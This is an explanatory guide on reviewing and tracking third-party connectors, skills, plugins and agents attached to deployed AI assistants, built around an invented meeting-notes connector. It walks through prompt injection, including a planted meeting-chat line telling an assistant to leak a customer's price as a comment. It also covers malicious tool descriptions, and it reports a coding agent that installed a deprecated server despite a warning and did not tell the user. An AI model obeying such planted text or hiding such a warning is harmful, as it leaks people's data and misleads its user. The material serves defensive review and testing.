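# Reviewing and Tagging Third-Party Tools, Plugins and Agents Before They Connect to Deployed AI Systems

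## What is attached to an AI system, and by whom

Third-party components are programs, written instructions and agents that outsiders make and that people inside an organisation attach to an AI system already in use. A language model by itself produces only text. To look up a calendar entry or change a customer record, it needs separate software that runs when the model calls it. Outside firms and individual developers now write a great deal of this software, and much of it reaches users unexamined. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of packages and that the major ones require no security review before publication.

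Organisations have four main instruments for controlling what is attached to their AI systems. An inventory lists the components in use. In a documented review, reviewers check a named version of a component against stated criteria and record a decision. A tag attaches information to a component, and a permit is an enforced permission that the organisation can withdraw.

The host system is the deployed AI system, meaning a model and the application around it. A component is anything that someone attaches to the host system. Many components connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when its maintainers released a new version in July 2026. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads,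 so the figure is better evidence of how much people are building than of how many organisations have attached a component.

### Publisher, platform and deploying organisation

At a hypothetical company, the AI assistant can read employees' mail and files. An employee wants to attach a meeting-notes connector from a small outside firm. The connector can search the transcripts of recorded calls and post comments on a meeting's notes, where everyone who attended can read them. She would paste in the connector's web address, sign in and accept the requested permissions, and from then on the assistant could use it.

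Those few clicks involve three parties. The publisher is the firm that makes and maintains the connector. The platform is the company or project whose directory or application offers components to users. The deploying organisation is the invented company, which runs the assistant for its own work. One business can be two of these. Anthropic, for example, which makes the Claude models, runs a directory of connectors and publishes some of them.

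Anthropic explains in its guide to that directory that a connector's developer operates it, decides which tools it offers and can change them at any time. Anthropic labels each listing by how closely it has reviewed the connector. But listing is optional, and a user who has the address of an unlisted connector can add it directly, without any review by Anthropic. The invented employee is about to do this, and unless someone at her company examines the connector first, its publisher may be the only one who has.

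Sometimes software, rather than a person, attaches new components. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that tools and agents can load new packages while they run, and that some agentic systems create sub-agents for parts of a task.

### The kinds of component

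Vendors use "plugin", "connector" and "extension" loosely, so product names are a poor guide to what a component is. Classifying components by whether they contribute code, instructions, data or a second decision-maker works better.

| Component | What it is | Main contribution | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | One operation that the model can request | Code | A description that the model reads |
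| Connector | A link to an outside service, usually through an MCP server | Data, and code that acts on the service | Descriptions of all its tools |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions for a kind of task | Instructions | Sometimes scripts and reference files |
| Plugin | A package of connectors, skills or both that installs in one step | Whatever its parts contribute | One installation for several things |
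| Attached agent | An AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools | A second decision-maker | Tools, instructions and data of its own |

An MCP server is the program that provides a connector's tools and data. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the AI application manages these connections by opening a separate client, a dedicated line of communication, for each server. A server can offer tools, data that the application may fetch, and ready-made prompts. So even a connector that someone installs only for its data usually includes written instructions for how the model should behave.

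A skill is mainly a set of written instructions for the model. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The host system loads a skill in stages. At startup, the model gets the name and description of every skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match, the model gets the full instructions, and it opens any further files or scripts only when the task calls for them. A reviewer who reads only the description has therefore read a small part of what the model may later follow.

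The host system sends a tool a request with particular inputs, but it gives an agent an objective and leaves it to work out the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a connector is a tool or an agent, since its publisher may have put a second model behind what looks like an ordinary search tool.

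### One tool call, step by step

Suppose that the invented company has attached the connector and the employee asks the assistant: "What did we promise the supplier on Tuesday?"

1. The application sends the model her question along with a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on OpenAI's models, these definitions go into the system message, the part of the input that normally carries the deploying organisation's own standing instructions.
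2. The model writes a call. This is a short piece of structured text that names the tool for searching notes and fills in the supplier's name and the date. Nothing has happened yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* has it.
3. The application executes the call, either by running code of its own or by passing the request to the connector's MCP server. Where the service requires a sign-in, some account's credentials go with the request: perhaps the employee's own, perhaps those of a shared account that the company set up. The service's logs will show that account, whoever or whatever composed the request.
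4. The result comes back as text. The application adds it to the conversation and sends everything to the model again, and the model either answers the employee or writes another call.

Anthropic explains that the model receives the schema and the result, but never the code that runs in between. If the invented connector also kept a copy of every search for its publisher's own use, the model's input would be the same.

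Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions, and it usually enters at step 4. The employee's question, the company's rules and the contents of a meeting note all reach the model as words in one long input, and nothing reliably stops the model from treating words in the note as a command. For example, a guest from the supplier could type a line into the meeting chat telling any AI assistant that reads the notes to find the customer's maximum price in recent mail and post it there as a comment. The connector then delivers the note to the model. If the model complies, it reads the mail with access it already has and calls the connector's comment tool to post the price where the guest can read it, all with every program working as its makers intended.

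Attackers can also exploit the tool description in step 1. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills in a public registry, notes that agents may treat tool descriptions from MCP servers as instructions, and that earlier researchers documented attacks through malicious or altered descriptions. The attacker here is the publisher or someone who has taken over the publisher's server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a milder version of the problem, in which models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

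Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the model's input still combines text from all the servers, and the model determines what goes into the next call. As a safeguard, the MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. Because these are recommendations, an application can omit both and still conform.

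A component's authority is what it can reach because someone has granted it access. For the hypothetical connector, that is the meeting notes. A component's capability is everything it could do or cause the host system to do, which in this case includes disclosing a price from a mailbox that nobody gave the connector access to.

### On the user's machine or on the publisher's server

A local MCP server is a program that the user downloads and runs on the same machine as the AI application. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns that such servers run with the same privileges as the application that launches them, unless someone confines them. An unconfined malicious server can therefore read or delete anything the application can. So an application that offers one-click installation must first show the user the exact command in full and obtain approval, though it is unclear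 how many users can judge whether such a command is safe.

A remote server runs on computers the publisher owns or rents. Its code does not run on the employee's laptop, which removes the worst of the local risk. However, the deploying organisation usually cannot examine the code, every call sends data outside the organisation, and the publisher can change the program at any time. The hypothetical meeting-notes connector is a remote server. With a local server, a reviewer can examine the code and require the organisation to use that exact version, though reading code has its own limits.

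A skill's scripts run wherever the host system runs them. Li and colleagues note that the same skill file runs in a sandbox (a confined environment) on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since gained isolation modes. A finding that a skill is safe in one host system is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in another, even if the skill itself is unchanged.

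### Why earlier safety tests do not cover a new component

The developer of a model normally tests it before release, but those tests cover the model only with the tools and texts that the testers gave it. A new component adds actions that were unavailable during the tests. It also adds new text to the model's input, some of it written by people the testers did not consider.

The larger problem comes from combining tools. In the invented company, the assistant could only read mail, so it couldn't send a price to the supplier. The connector could only search notes and post comments, so it didn't have the price. The leak required both, and a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. A developer can't test every combination in advance, because twenty optional connectors allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different sets.

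Adding more tools can make a model worse at choosing among them, even when none of them is malicious. OpenAI suggests, as a soft guideline, that developers keep fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, and advises them to measure performance with different numbers of functions. A model may also use a tool to carry out a dangerous request that it would refuse in conversation. Koc and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that safe behaviour in text does not transfer to tool calls.

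The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents throughout development under changes in tools, models and access to resources. This is official advice, not a measurement of how much results change when someone adds a connector. The developer's tests are still useful, because a model that resisted injected instructions in testing will probably resist some of them in a meeting note. But only the deploying organisation knows which components it has combined, so nobody else will test that combination if it doesn't.

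### How the formats arose

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in 2023. According to Li and colleagues, each plugin declared its permitted operations in a typed manifest, ran entirely on its provider's servers and passed a mandatory review before entering the store. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down on April 9, 2024. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to reduce the number of integrations needed. Connecting ten applications to fifty services could require as many as 500 separate integrations, whereas with a shared protocol each of the sixty implements it once. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs the protocol, says its designers first envisioned a single application communicating with a program on the same machine. Users typically installed MCP servers directly from source repositories, without central review. Skills followed in October 2025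 and became an open standard that December. They let people who cannot program write components, and several dozen agent products now accept them. Li and colleagues treat the plugin store as the benchmark and the later formats as a decline from it. However, Koc and colleagues cite a systematic evaluation of ChatGPT plugins that raised privacy and safety concerns and attributed them to third-party authorship and reliance on natural-language descriptions.

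## Inventories: knowing which components are attached

An inventory lists the components attached to an organisation's AI systems and records where each one is attached, who attached it and what it can access. Because components arrive by many routes, the deploying organisation has to compile its inventory from several partial lists.

### What a useful record holds

Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, advises software teams to start with a plain table, in a spreadsheet if need be. His columns are the component's name, the tools and data it may use, the limits on what it may do and who may change it, a named owner, the source and hash, and the date of the last review. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The host system, the credentials that the component uses and an expiry date deserve columns too. For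 the invented meeting-notes connector, the row might look like this on the day the employee asks for it:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Meeting-notes connector, a remote MCP server with two tools: search notes, post comments |
| Version or hash | No version number published; hash of the tool names, descriptions and schemas received on 2 November 2026 |
| Publisher | The small outside firm, with the address of its security contact |
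| Host system | The company assistant, which can read mail and files |
| Owner | The employee who asked for it |
| Credentials | Access token for her own notes account, good for searching and commenting |
| Data reached | Directly: transcripts of recorded calls. Through the assistant: mail and files |
| Review status | Requested, not reviewed |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, unless the owner renews it |

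The version entry is the weakest. The connector is a remote server, so the company can hash only the text the server sends. That hash stays the same if the publisher rewrites the server's program without changing the text.

The "Data reached" column needs to list both the data the connector can access itself and any other data it could expose through the host system. The second part depends on the host, so the same connector needs a separate row if another team attaches it to an assistant that handles customer accounts.

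The company uses the credentials entry to identify what to revoke when something goes wrong. This matters because, according to *Threat Research* from Okta, which sells sign-in software, the most common ways of authorising an AI agent expose highly privileged secrets. If the row contained only the word "connected", an attacker could keep using a key while an investigator worked out which one to revoke.

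Recording an owner and an expiry date for each component keeps the inventory up to date. Trent recommends removing anything that has lost its owner and reviewing unused skills every quarter. Expiry dates automate part of this, since the company can probably do without a connector that nobody cares enough to renew.

### What is inside a component, and what is attached

Software suppliers already produce software bills of materials (SBOMs), which people easily confuse with inventories. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the parts inside a program, such as its libraries and their versions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised SBOMs in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025), and tools can now generate them from compiled programs, package metadata or source code. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names three main standards: SPDX, CycloneDX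 and SWID tags. When a researcher finds a flaw in a common library, an organisation that holds SBOMs can search them for that library instead of writing to every supplier.

An SBOM for the invented connector might list a web framework, a database driver and a few hundred smaller libraries. The inventory row lists the assistant and the mailbox, which the SBOM would omit, but none of the libraries, so the company needs both documents. For a remote server, the company has no code from which to generate an SBOM, so it also needs the publisher's help.

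Ordinary SBOMs also omit the tool names, descriptions and schemas that influence the model's behavior, which is why *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) treats an MCP server as more than an installed package. Two servers with identical libraries could therefore affect the same assistant very differently.

AI bills of materials are meant to close this gap by adding models, datasets and prompts to the list. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) specifies one that covers every skill an agent has and the skills those depend on. Each entry lists the skill's name, version, hash, declared permissions, dependencies, trust score and any known flaws. The format is compatible with CycloneDX, so the vulnerability software that companies already run can read it. However, publishers declare the permissions themselves, and a script may do more than its publisher declared.

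*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would list everything that influences an agent while it runs, including its system prompt, its initial memory and each connected MCP server. It would overlap with an inventory because it would cover attached components as well as internal ones. It is still a concept, with no ratified standard or working tool.

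### Four ways to find components

The first place to look is the AI application itself. An administrator of a company-wide assistant may be able to list the connectors and skills that employees have switched on, in which case the invented connector appears as soon as the employee adds it. But the list covers only that platform. It omits anything a colleague connects to a second assistant through a private account, or a developer connects to another vendor's coding agent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP by default provides no record of who connected to which server, when and for what purpose. What an administrator can see therefore depends on what each vendor chose to log.

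Accounts and access tokens leave a second trace. When the employee signs in to the notes service, the service issues a token, a string of characters that lets the assistant act for her without her password. The company has a record of the connection if she signs in through its own sign-in system, but not if she registered with a private address. A skill that consists only of instructions needs no sign-in, so it leaves no such trace. Connections are hardest to identify when a developer pastes an existing key into a component's settings, because the component's activity then looks like that of the account the key belongs to.

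Monitoring users' machines works best for local components. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on Windows laptops, explain that applications such as Claude Desktop, Codex and Cursor list their MCP servers in configuration files in the user's profile. A monitoring program can collect those files from every company laptop, even when the agent isn't running. Many applications also read configuration files inside individual project folders, which the study's detector doesn't check. Configuration files name the servers but don't show what the servers did. Ordinary security software records files and processes, but it also misses the agent's tool calls, as *ADR* (2026) notes.

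Home-made agents are harder to find than packaged ones. A working agent can be a Python script of a few dozen lines, and a list of installed products will show only Python. A detector could instead look for the script's behaviour, since it keeps a connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with pairs of programs that were identical except that one talked to an AI model and the other to some other service. Two detection rules that looked only at processes and connections flagged every non-AI program as an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program contacts, flagged none of the non-AI programs and found each of the 12 test agents in most runs.

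Those results come from one workstation and agents the researchers wrote themselves, so they are better evidence of where a method fails than of how often it would succeed in a real company. The detector caught an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. It missed agents running inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that many Windows developers use.

Network traffic is the fourth source. Web gateways compare the addresses that company machines contact with a catalogue of known services. The catalogue for Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps lists more than 31,000 applications and has a category for MCP servers. By design, the product can't discover an application that isn't listed, and a small notes firm could easily be missing. Canale and Soulis list further gaps. A gateway detects a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved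 script look the same if they call the same provider. It also can't monitor many laptops once they leave the office, and it never detects an agent that uses a model on the laptop itself.

The invented connector's traffic may not touch the company's network. If the assistant runs in its vendor's cloud, each call goes straight from the vendor's servers to the publisher's. The company should then expect to find the connector in platform records or sign-in traces, but not on the laptop or the network. A local server that a coding agent has installed, however, may be detectable only on the laptop.

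### Coding agents that install abandoned servers

Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, documented such local servers in November 2026. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a Glow Labs example in which a developer told a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" without naming a package. GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but the agent chose an old Anthropic demonstration server from an archived repository whose maintainers have ruled out further security updates.

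Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers no longer support, was installed or suggested. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the old name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the sample excluded sessions with a current server, the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers in general. Some of the sessions also ended with a suggestion and no installation. The behaviour isn't peculiar to one product, since Glow Labs saw it in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

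Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent run any command on the developer's machine, even though the developer approved only web browsing. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it there. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses it. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

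Ordinary inventories miss these servers because of how they start. The agent runs them through npx, a command that fetches a package from the public npm registry and runs it in one step. Three kinds of software that a company might rely on then fail for different reasons:

- A software inventory looks for installed applications, and npx doesn't register one.
- A dependency checker reads the file in which a project lists its packages. The server isn't in that file, and the flaws have no entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
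- Security software on the laptop sees a trusted program fetch a public package at the agent's request, which looks like routine development work.

The server's name is listed in the agent's MCP configuration. Help Net Security advises security teams to search those files for the deprecated names, which a company can do without new tools. Asking the agent to check first is less reliable. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

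### How many agents organisations have missed

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The figure comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and co-wrote the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

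The headline overstates the survey results. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered, in the past year, at least one AI agent or workflow that security or IT staff had not known about. An agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it. Companies that search hard will also report more discoveries, so a high figure may partly reflect thorough searching. "Workflow" can include fairly simple automations, and one discovery in a year was enough to count. The 41% who had made such discoveries more than once are better evidence of a recurring problem.

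The survey is more informative about confidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's report on the results, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% had high confidence in their view of their agents. If both that figure and the 82% who had found an agent they had missed refer to all respondents, at least half (68 + 82 − 100 = 50%) were confident and had also found a missed agent. Some may have become confident because of what they found. Still, half is a lot, and there is similar evidence from older research on unapproved software. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved software their companies use.

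The expiry field is relevant here because only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Many inventories therefore probably list unused agents that still hold working credentials.

These percentages are rough. In a second Alliance survey, published the same month and commissioned by another vendor, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, according to Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The Token Security survey's figure for incidents was 65%. Because two surveys by the same body differ by 18 points, the 82% is best read as "most of those who answered".

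### Estimating what nobody has found

A company with two discovery methods can roughly estimate how many attached components it has missed. The technique is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish are in the next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sign-in traces turn up 60 components and a scan of laptops turns up 50, and that 30 components are on both lists. The scan has found 30 of the 60 components in the sign-in traces, or half. If it finds half of all components, then its 50 are half of the total:

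estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different components, so about 20 remain unseen.

This works only if the methods are independent, meaning that a component in the sign-in traces is no more likely than any other to show up in the scan. Usually it is more likely, because both methods easily find a popular component with a company sign-in on a company laptop, and both tend to miss a script that a developer runs once a week with a pasted key. The overlap then consists largely of easy cases, which makes the scan look more thorough than it is.

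Suppose the scan finds half of the components in the sign-in traces but only a quarter of the rest. It found 20 components outside the traces, so there must be 80 outside them in all. The true total is then 60 + 80 = 140, and 60 components are unseen instead of 20. The company's two lists would be the same in either case, so it could not tell from them which total was correct.

The estimate can also come out too high. This happens when one method covers mostly remote connectors and the other mostly local servers, which shrinks the overlap, or when staff don't notice that a file name on one list and a firm's name on the other refer to the same component. But when two methods share blind spots, as most do to some degree, it is safer to treat 20 as a minimum.

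### Is a list worth anything without enforcement?

An inventory does not prevent anything by itself. An article in The Hacker News, a security news site, calls an inventory without enforcement "another static asset list", which may show that an agent exists but not whether its access is appropriate or when someone should withdraw it. The article promotes Token Security's products, but the objection is sound. Entering the invented connector in the table does not change what it can reach, and a company that mistakes the table for a control may be worse off than one that knows it has no control in place.

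The Cloud Security Alliance argues that approval rules and access limits work only on agents that somebody knows about. Canale and Soulis make the same point with an earlier study of 27 unapproved systems. Organisations phased out, replaced or began managing those systems, which they could do only after identifying them.

A host system can block components that no one has discovered by refusing every component that isn't on an approved list. But somebody has to compile that list, which is itself a kind of inventory, and the refusal works only in host systems that the organisation controls. The organisation still has to discover a developer's own script or an assistant in a private account before it can act on either.

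Canale and Soulis use a simple model of unapproved tools to explore how far an organisation would get by only finding and removing components. In one version, each employee who uses an unapproved agent creates half a tool a month, and some of the existing tools create further tools on their own, which adds 10% to the stock each month. A fixed share of the stock also disappears each month because the organisation finds and retires tools or people abandon them. If that share is 5%, the stock grows without limit. If it is 15%, the stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee, ten times the level in the model without agents.

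The numbers are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often such tools create others, and whether runaway growth occurs depends on that rate. Even so, the model makes it plausible that an organisation that only finds and removes components will still have many of them, and that it also has to limit what people and agents can attach.

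## What a documented safety review examines

In the invented company's inventory, the meeting-notes connector has the status "Requested, not reviewed". Somebody must carry out a documented review to change that status. A documented review is a recorded examination of a named version of a component against stated criteria, with a decision and a responsible person. The record names the version so that staff can later check whether the connector in use is the one the reviewer examined. It states the criteria because otherwise "approved" may mean only that the reviewer noticed nothing odd. It names the responsible person so that staff know whom to ask about the decision if the connector causes a problem.

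### Listings, scans, functional tests and audits

A directory listing shows only that a platform has agreed to display a component. Anthropic, for example, now lists a connector by default after an automatic scan, and only some connectors get a closer look. Vendors themselves confuse a listing with a review. *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory*, Tallyfy's guide for other software firms, states that "acceptance itself is the verified status", which is no longer true and may never have been.

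An automated screen uses a scanner to check for signs of risk. It is practical to run on every submission, but it has trouble with instructions in ordinary language. Red Hat (2026), in a guide to securing plugins for Claude Code, calls prompt injection through a plugin's skill files the most dangerous attack surface and says that it has no automated defence. Anthropic and OpenAI both scan skills, so the second claim is too strong if taken literally, but it would be fair to say that there is no dependable automated defence.

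In a functional test, someone runs each tool to see whether it works. A connector that answers every search correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger would pass. Anthropic's closest review of connectors includes such a test, and Anthropic warns users that the review "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* said the same review covered "quality and security". Anthropic now describes it as covering quality and compatibility, which is closer to what a functional test can establish.

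A security audit goes deeper. Specialists look for flaws in a program and the machines it runs on, usually with the owner's permission to attack them. But an auditor could find the notes firm's server well built without knowing that the invented company will connect it to an assistant that reads mail. A reviewer can use an audit report as evidence, but still has to decide about one particular use of the connector in one host system.

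### Who publishes it, and what code runs where

A deploying organisation can draw its review criteria from existing directory rules. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, dated April 15, 2026, sets out what the company admits to its directories (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* do the same for the directory that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex share. Both are rules for publishers, but a reviewer can turn most of them into questions.

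A review establishes the publisher's identity first because many later answers rest on the publisher's word. OpenAI accepts submissions only from people and businesses whose identity it has verified. It also makes publishers prove that they control the server's domain by posting a string of characters supplied by OpenAI at a set address on that domain. Anthropic's policy makes developers responsible for verifying that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't ask for technical proof of domain ownership. The invented company can confirm in a few minutes that the connector's address belongs to the firm named in the privacy policy. This check shows whom to hold responsible, but not whether the firm is honest.

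The reviewer then establishes what code runs and on whose machine. For a plugin, the reviewer can read the files. Anthropic ties each validation result to one commit, a saved state of the publisher's code, so the result no longer applies if the publisher changes the code. For a remote server, even the platform has little to read. OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool definitions but not of the program behind them, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The reviewer should therefore record the invented connector's code as "not examined".

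### What the descriptions tell the model

The reviewer should read every tool description and skill file in full, because the model may follow anything in them. Anthropic and OpenAI both require descriptions to match what a tool does. Under Anthropic's rules, descriptions must be narrow and unambiguous, and they must not promise features that don't exist or leave out functions a user wouldn't expect. OpenAI also asks for limitations and side effects, and may reject a plugin if a tool's behaviour is unclear from its description.

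Suppose the invented connector's search tool comes with the advice "use this whenever the user mentions a customer". The advice contains nothing false, but it would lead the assistant to send queries to the notes firm during work unrelated to meetings. OpenAI forbids descriptions that recommend such broad triggering, and both companies forbid text that steers the model towards or away from other publishers' tools. OpenAI lists "pick_me", "best" and "official" as examples of wording to avoid in tool names.

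Anthropic bans hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions outright, so a reviewer can reject a component that contains a block of unreadable text without decoding it. OpenAI bans instructions with particular aims, such as seeking secrets, directing unauthorised transfers of data or overriding the platform's safeguards, whether or not they are encoded. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply, and a deploying organisation would do well to copy it.

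Anthropic also forbids components from directing Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. For example, a skill might consist of one sentence telling the model to follow the instructions on a web page. The page could contain harmless formatting advice on the day of the review and different instructions a week later, with no change to the skill. OpenAI's guidelines have no equally direct ban.

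### Operations behind a single tool

OpenAI requires a separate tool, with its own description and input schema, for each operation the model can call. Publishers may not use a "generic executor" to enable operations they have not individually exposed for review.

The invented connector could offer only two tools, "list operations" and "run operation". The model would call the first to learn what the server can do, then pass the name of an operation and its inputs to the second. A reviewer would see two short definitions but no description or schema for the operations themselves, which might include searching, commenting, deleting a transcript and sharing a recording with an outsider.

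Such a design also defeats other controls. In a tool's annotations, the publisher states whether the tool only reads data or can also destroy it. Applications may use these annotations to decide when to ask the user first, but here one annotation would have to cover both searching and deleting. If the publisher later added an operation, the two definitions and their hash in the company's inventory would stay the same.

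Publishers can reasonably want an executor, because a large service may have hundreds of operations and a model chooses less well from a long list of tools. OpenAI's rule requires them to expose fewer operations instead, which also leaves the reviewer less to examine.

Anthropic's rule is looser. It rejects a tool that can both read and write, such as a catch-all tool that accepts any type of web request. But it allows tools that let the model write the URL path or request body, as long as the description names the service's API or links to its documentation. Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting but doesn't require them. A single write tool could therefore perform every write operation the API offers, and a company that finds one should review it as if the publisher had listed all those operations.

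### Access, data and money

To judge access, the reviewer compares the permissions the component requests with what its tools need. The invented connector needs to search notes and post comments. If its sign-in page also requested permission to delete recordings, the reviewer should ask why. OpenAI limits permission requests to what the plugin needs to function. The reviewer must also consider what the host system can reach, in this case mail and files, because a platform that reviews only the connector doesn't know about that access.

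The review also examines what data leaves the organisation. Anthropic allows a component to collect only the context it needs, and no extra conversation data "even for logging purposes". It also bars components from extracting Claude's memory, chat history or users' files. OpenAI bars tools from requesting whole conversations or "just in case" fields, and says they shouldn't return session identifiers or logging data that the user's request doesn't require.

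OpenAI also forbids plugins from collecting or processing payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers, and passwords or keys. This rule is easy to enforce on a form with labelled fields, but much harder to enforce on meeting transcripts, since somebody may well read out a password. The company can log what its assistant sends to the notes firm, but it has only the privacy policy to rely on for what the firm keeps and for how long.

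Both platforms mostly exclude components that handle money instead of examining them closely. Anthropic doesn't admit software that transfers money or cryptocurrency or executes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. OpenAI also bans money transfers, crypto transfers and investment trades, but allows plugins to sell physical goods, though not digital goods or subscriptions. Buyers normally pay on the seller's own site. A plausible reason for these limits is that payments are hard to reverse and an obvious target for prompt injection. An organisation deploying an AI system could likewise keep a short list of components it won't connect, however well they do in review.

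### What it does under test

Anthropic's policy requires a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. OpenAI asks for an account that reviewers can log in to without a code sent to someone's phone, five test cases in which the plugin should act, and three in which it should not.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* gives sample test cases for a fictional notes plugin. The positive cases include finding notes about a launch and listing action items without inventing owners or deadlines. In the negative cases, the user asks the plugin to transfer $100, delete all notes, or show notes from a workspace the user can't access. These are sensible tests of how the plugin handles its user's requests, but none includes a note in which someone else has planted an instruction, which is the main danger for the invented connector.

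The company has to add that test itself, in its own assistant, with a dummy mailbox. A tester could write in a meeting note that any AI assistant reading it should post the word "heron" as a comment, then ask the assistant an ordinary question about the meeting. One run isn't enough, because a model can act differently on the same prompt. If the assistant ignores the instruction in all of 20 independent runs, the true rate at which it follows the instruction could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs in which the assistant never follows the instruction, and the result would still apply only to that wording.

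### How a submission moves through each platform

The publisher of a remote connector submits it to Anthropic through a ten-step online form, open to anyone with a paid Claude plan. The publisher enters the server's address, and the form retrieves the list of tools and flags missing annotations. The next steps cover the listing, the company, sign-in and data handling. The publisher then confirms having run every tool and accepts seven policy statements, including some on prompt injection and financial transactions. Anthropic then scans the submission and lists it by default.

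Anthropic may move a connector to closer review if an automatic assessment flags it as highly useful to Claude users. Usefulness is an odd proxy for risk, though a popular connector can harm more people. The policy requires every developer to provide a test account, but a reviewer asks for access to it only during closer review, so Anthropic staff have probably never signed in to many of the connectors in the directory.

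Plugins go through a different process. The publisher names a code repository, Anthropic validates the files, and a security scan follows. A version may pass, fail or be held for a human reviewer. If it fails, the publisher may see a category such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes, so a person is involved, which may not be the case for a connector. The publisher can appeal each decision once.

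OpenAI opened its directory to outside submissions in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A publisher with a verified identity uploads the plugin as a ZIP file, and automated checks examine its metadata and skills. If the plugin has a remote server, the publisher proves control of the domain, and OpenAI scans the tools and stores their descriptions, schemas and annotations. The publisher then adds test cases, a video walkthrough and sign-in details, and submits everything for review. OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a person may not test every plugin. Once OpenAI approves the plugin, the publisher decides when to make it public.

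OpenAI commonly rejects submissions because reviewers can't sign in, a test case gives the wrong result, an annotation doesn't fit the tool, or the server returns personal data that the privacy policy doesn't disclose. OpenAI also tells publishers that Claude listings and approvals don't transfer to its platform.

### A sample review record

Here is what the invented company might write after its own review:

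| Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Component and version | Meeting-notes connector, remote server, no version number; hash of tool definitions received on 9 November 2026 |
| Use | Searching call notes from the company assistant, sales team only |
| Publisher | Small outside firm; domain matches the firm in the privacy policy; security contact answered within two days |
| Code | Runs on the publisher's server; not examined |
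| Descriptions | Both read in full. Search tool asked to run "whenever the user mentions a customer"; publisher narrowed this on 9 November |
| Access | Searching and commenting in the user's own notes account. The assistant adds mail and files |
| Data leaving | Search terms and comments. Publisher says it deletes searches after 30 days; not verified |
| Tests | Eight ordinary cases passed. Assistant obeyed an instruction planted in a note in 3 of 20 runs |
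| Decision | Approved for searching. Comment tool refused |
| Conditions | New review if the hash changes or the assistant gains access to another system; expires 31 January 2027 |
| Responsible | Named security engineer, 12 November 2026 |

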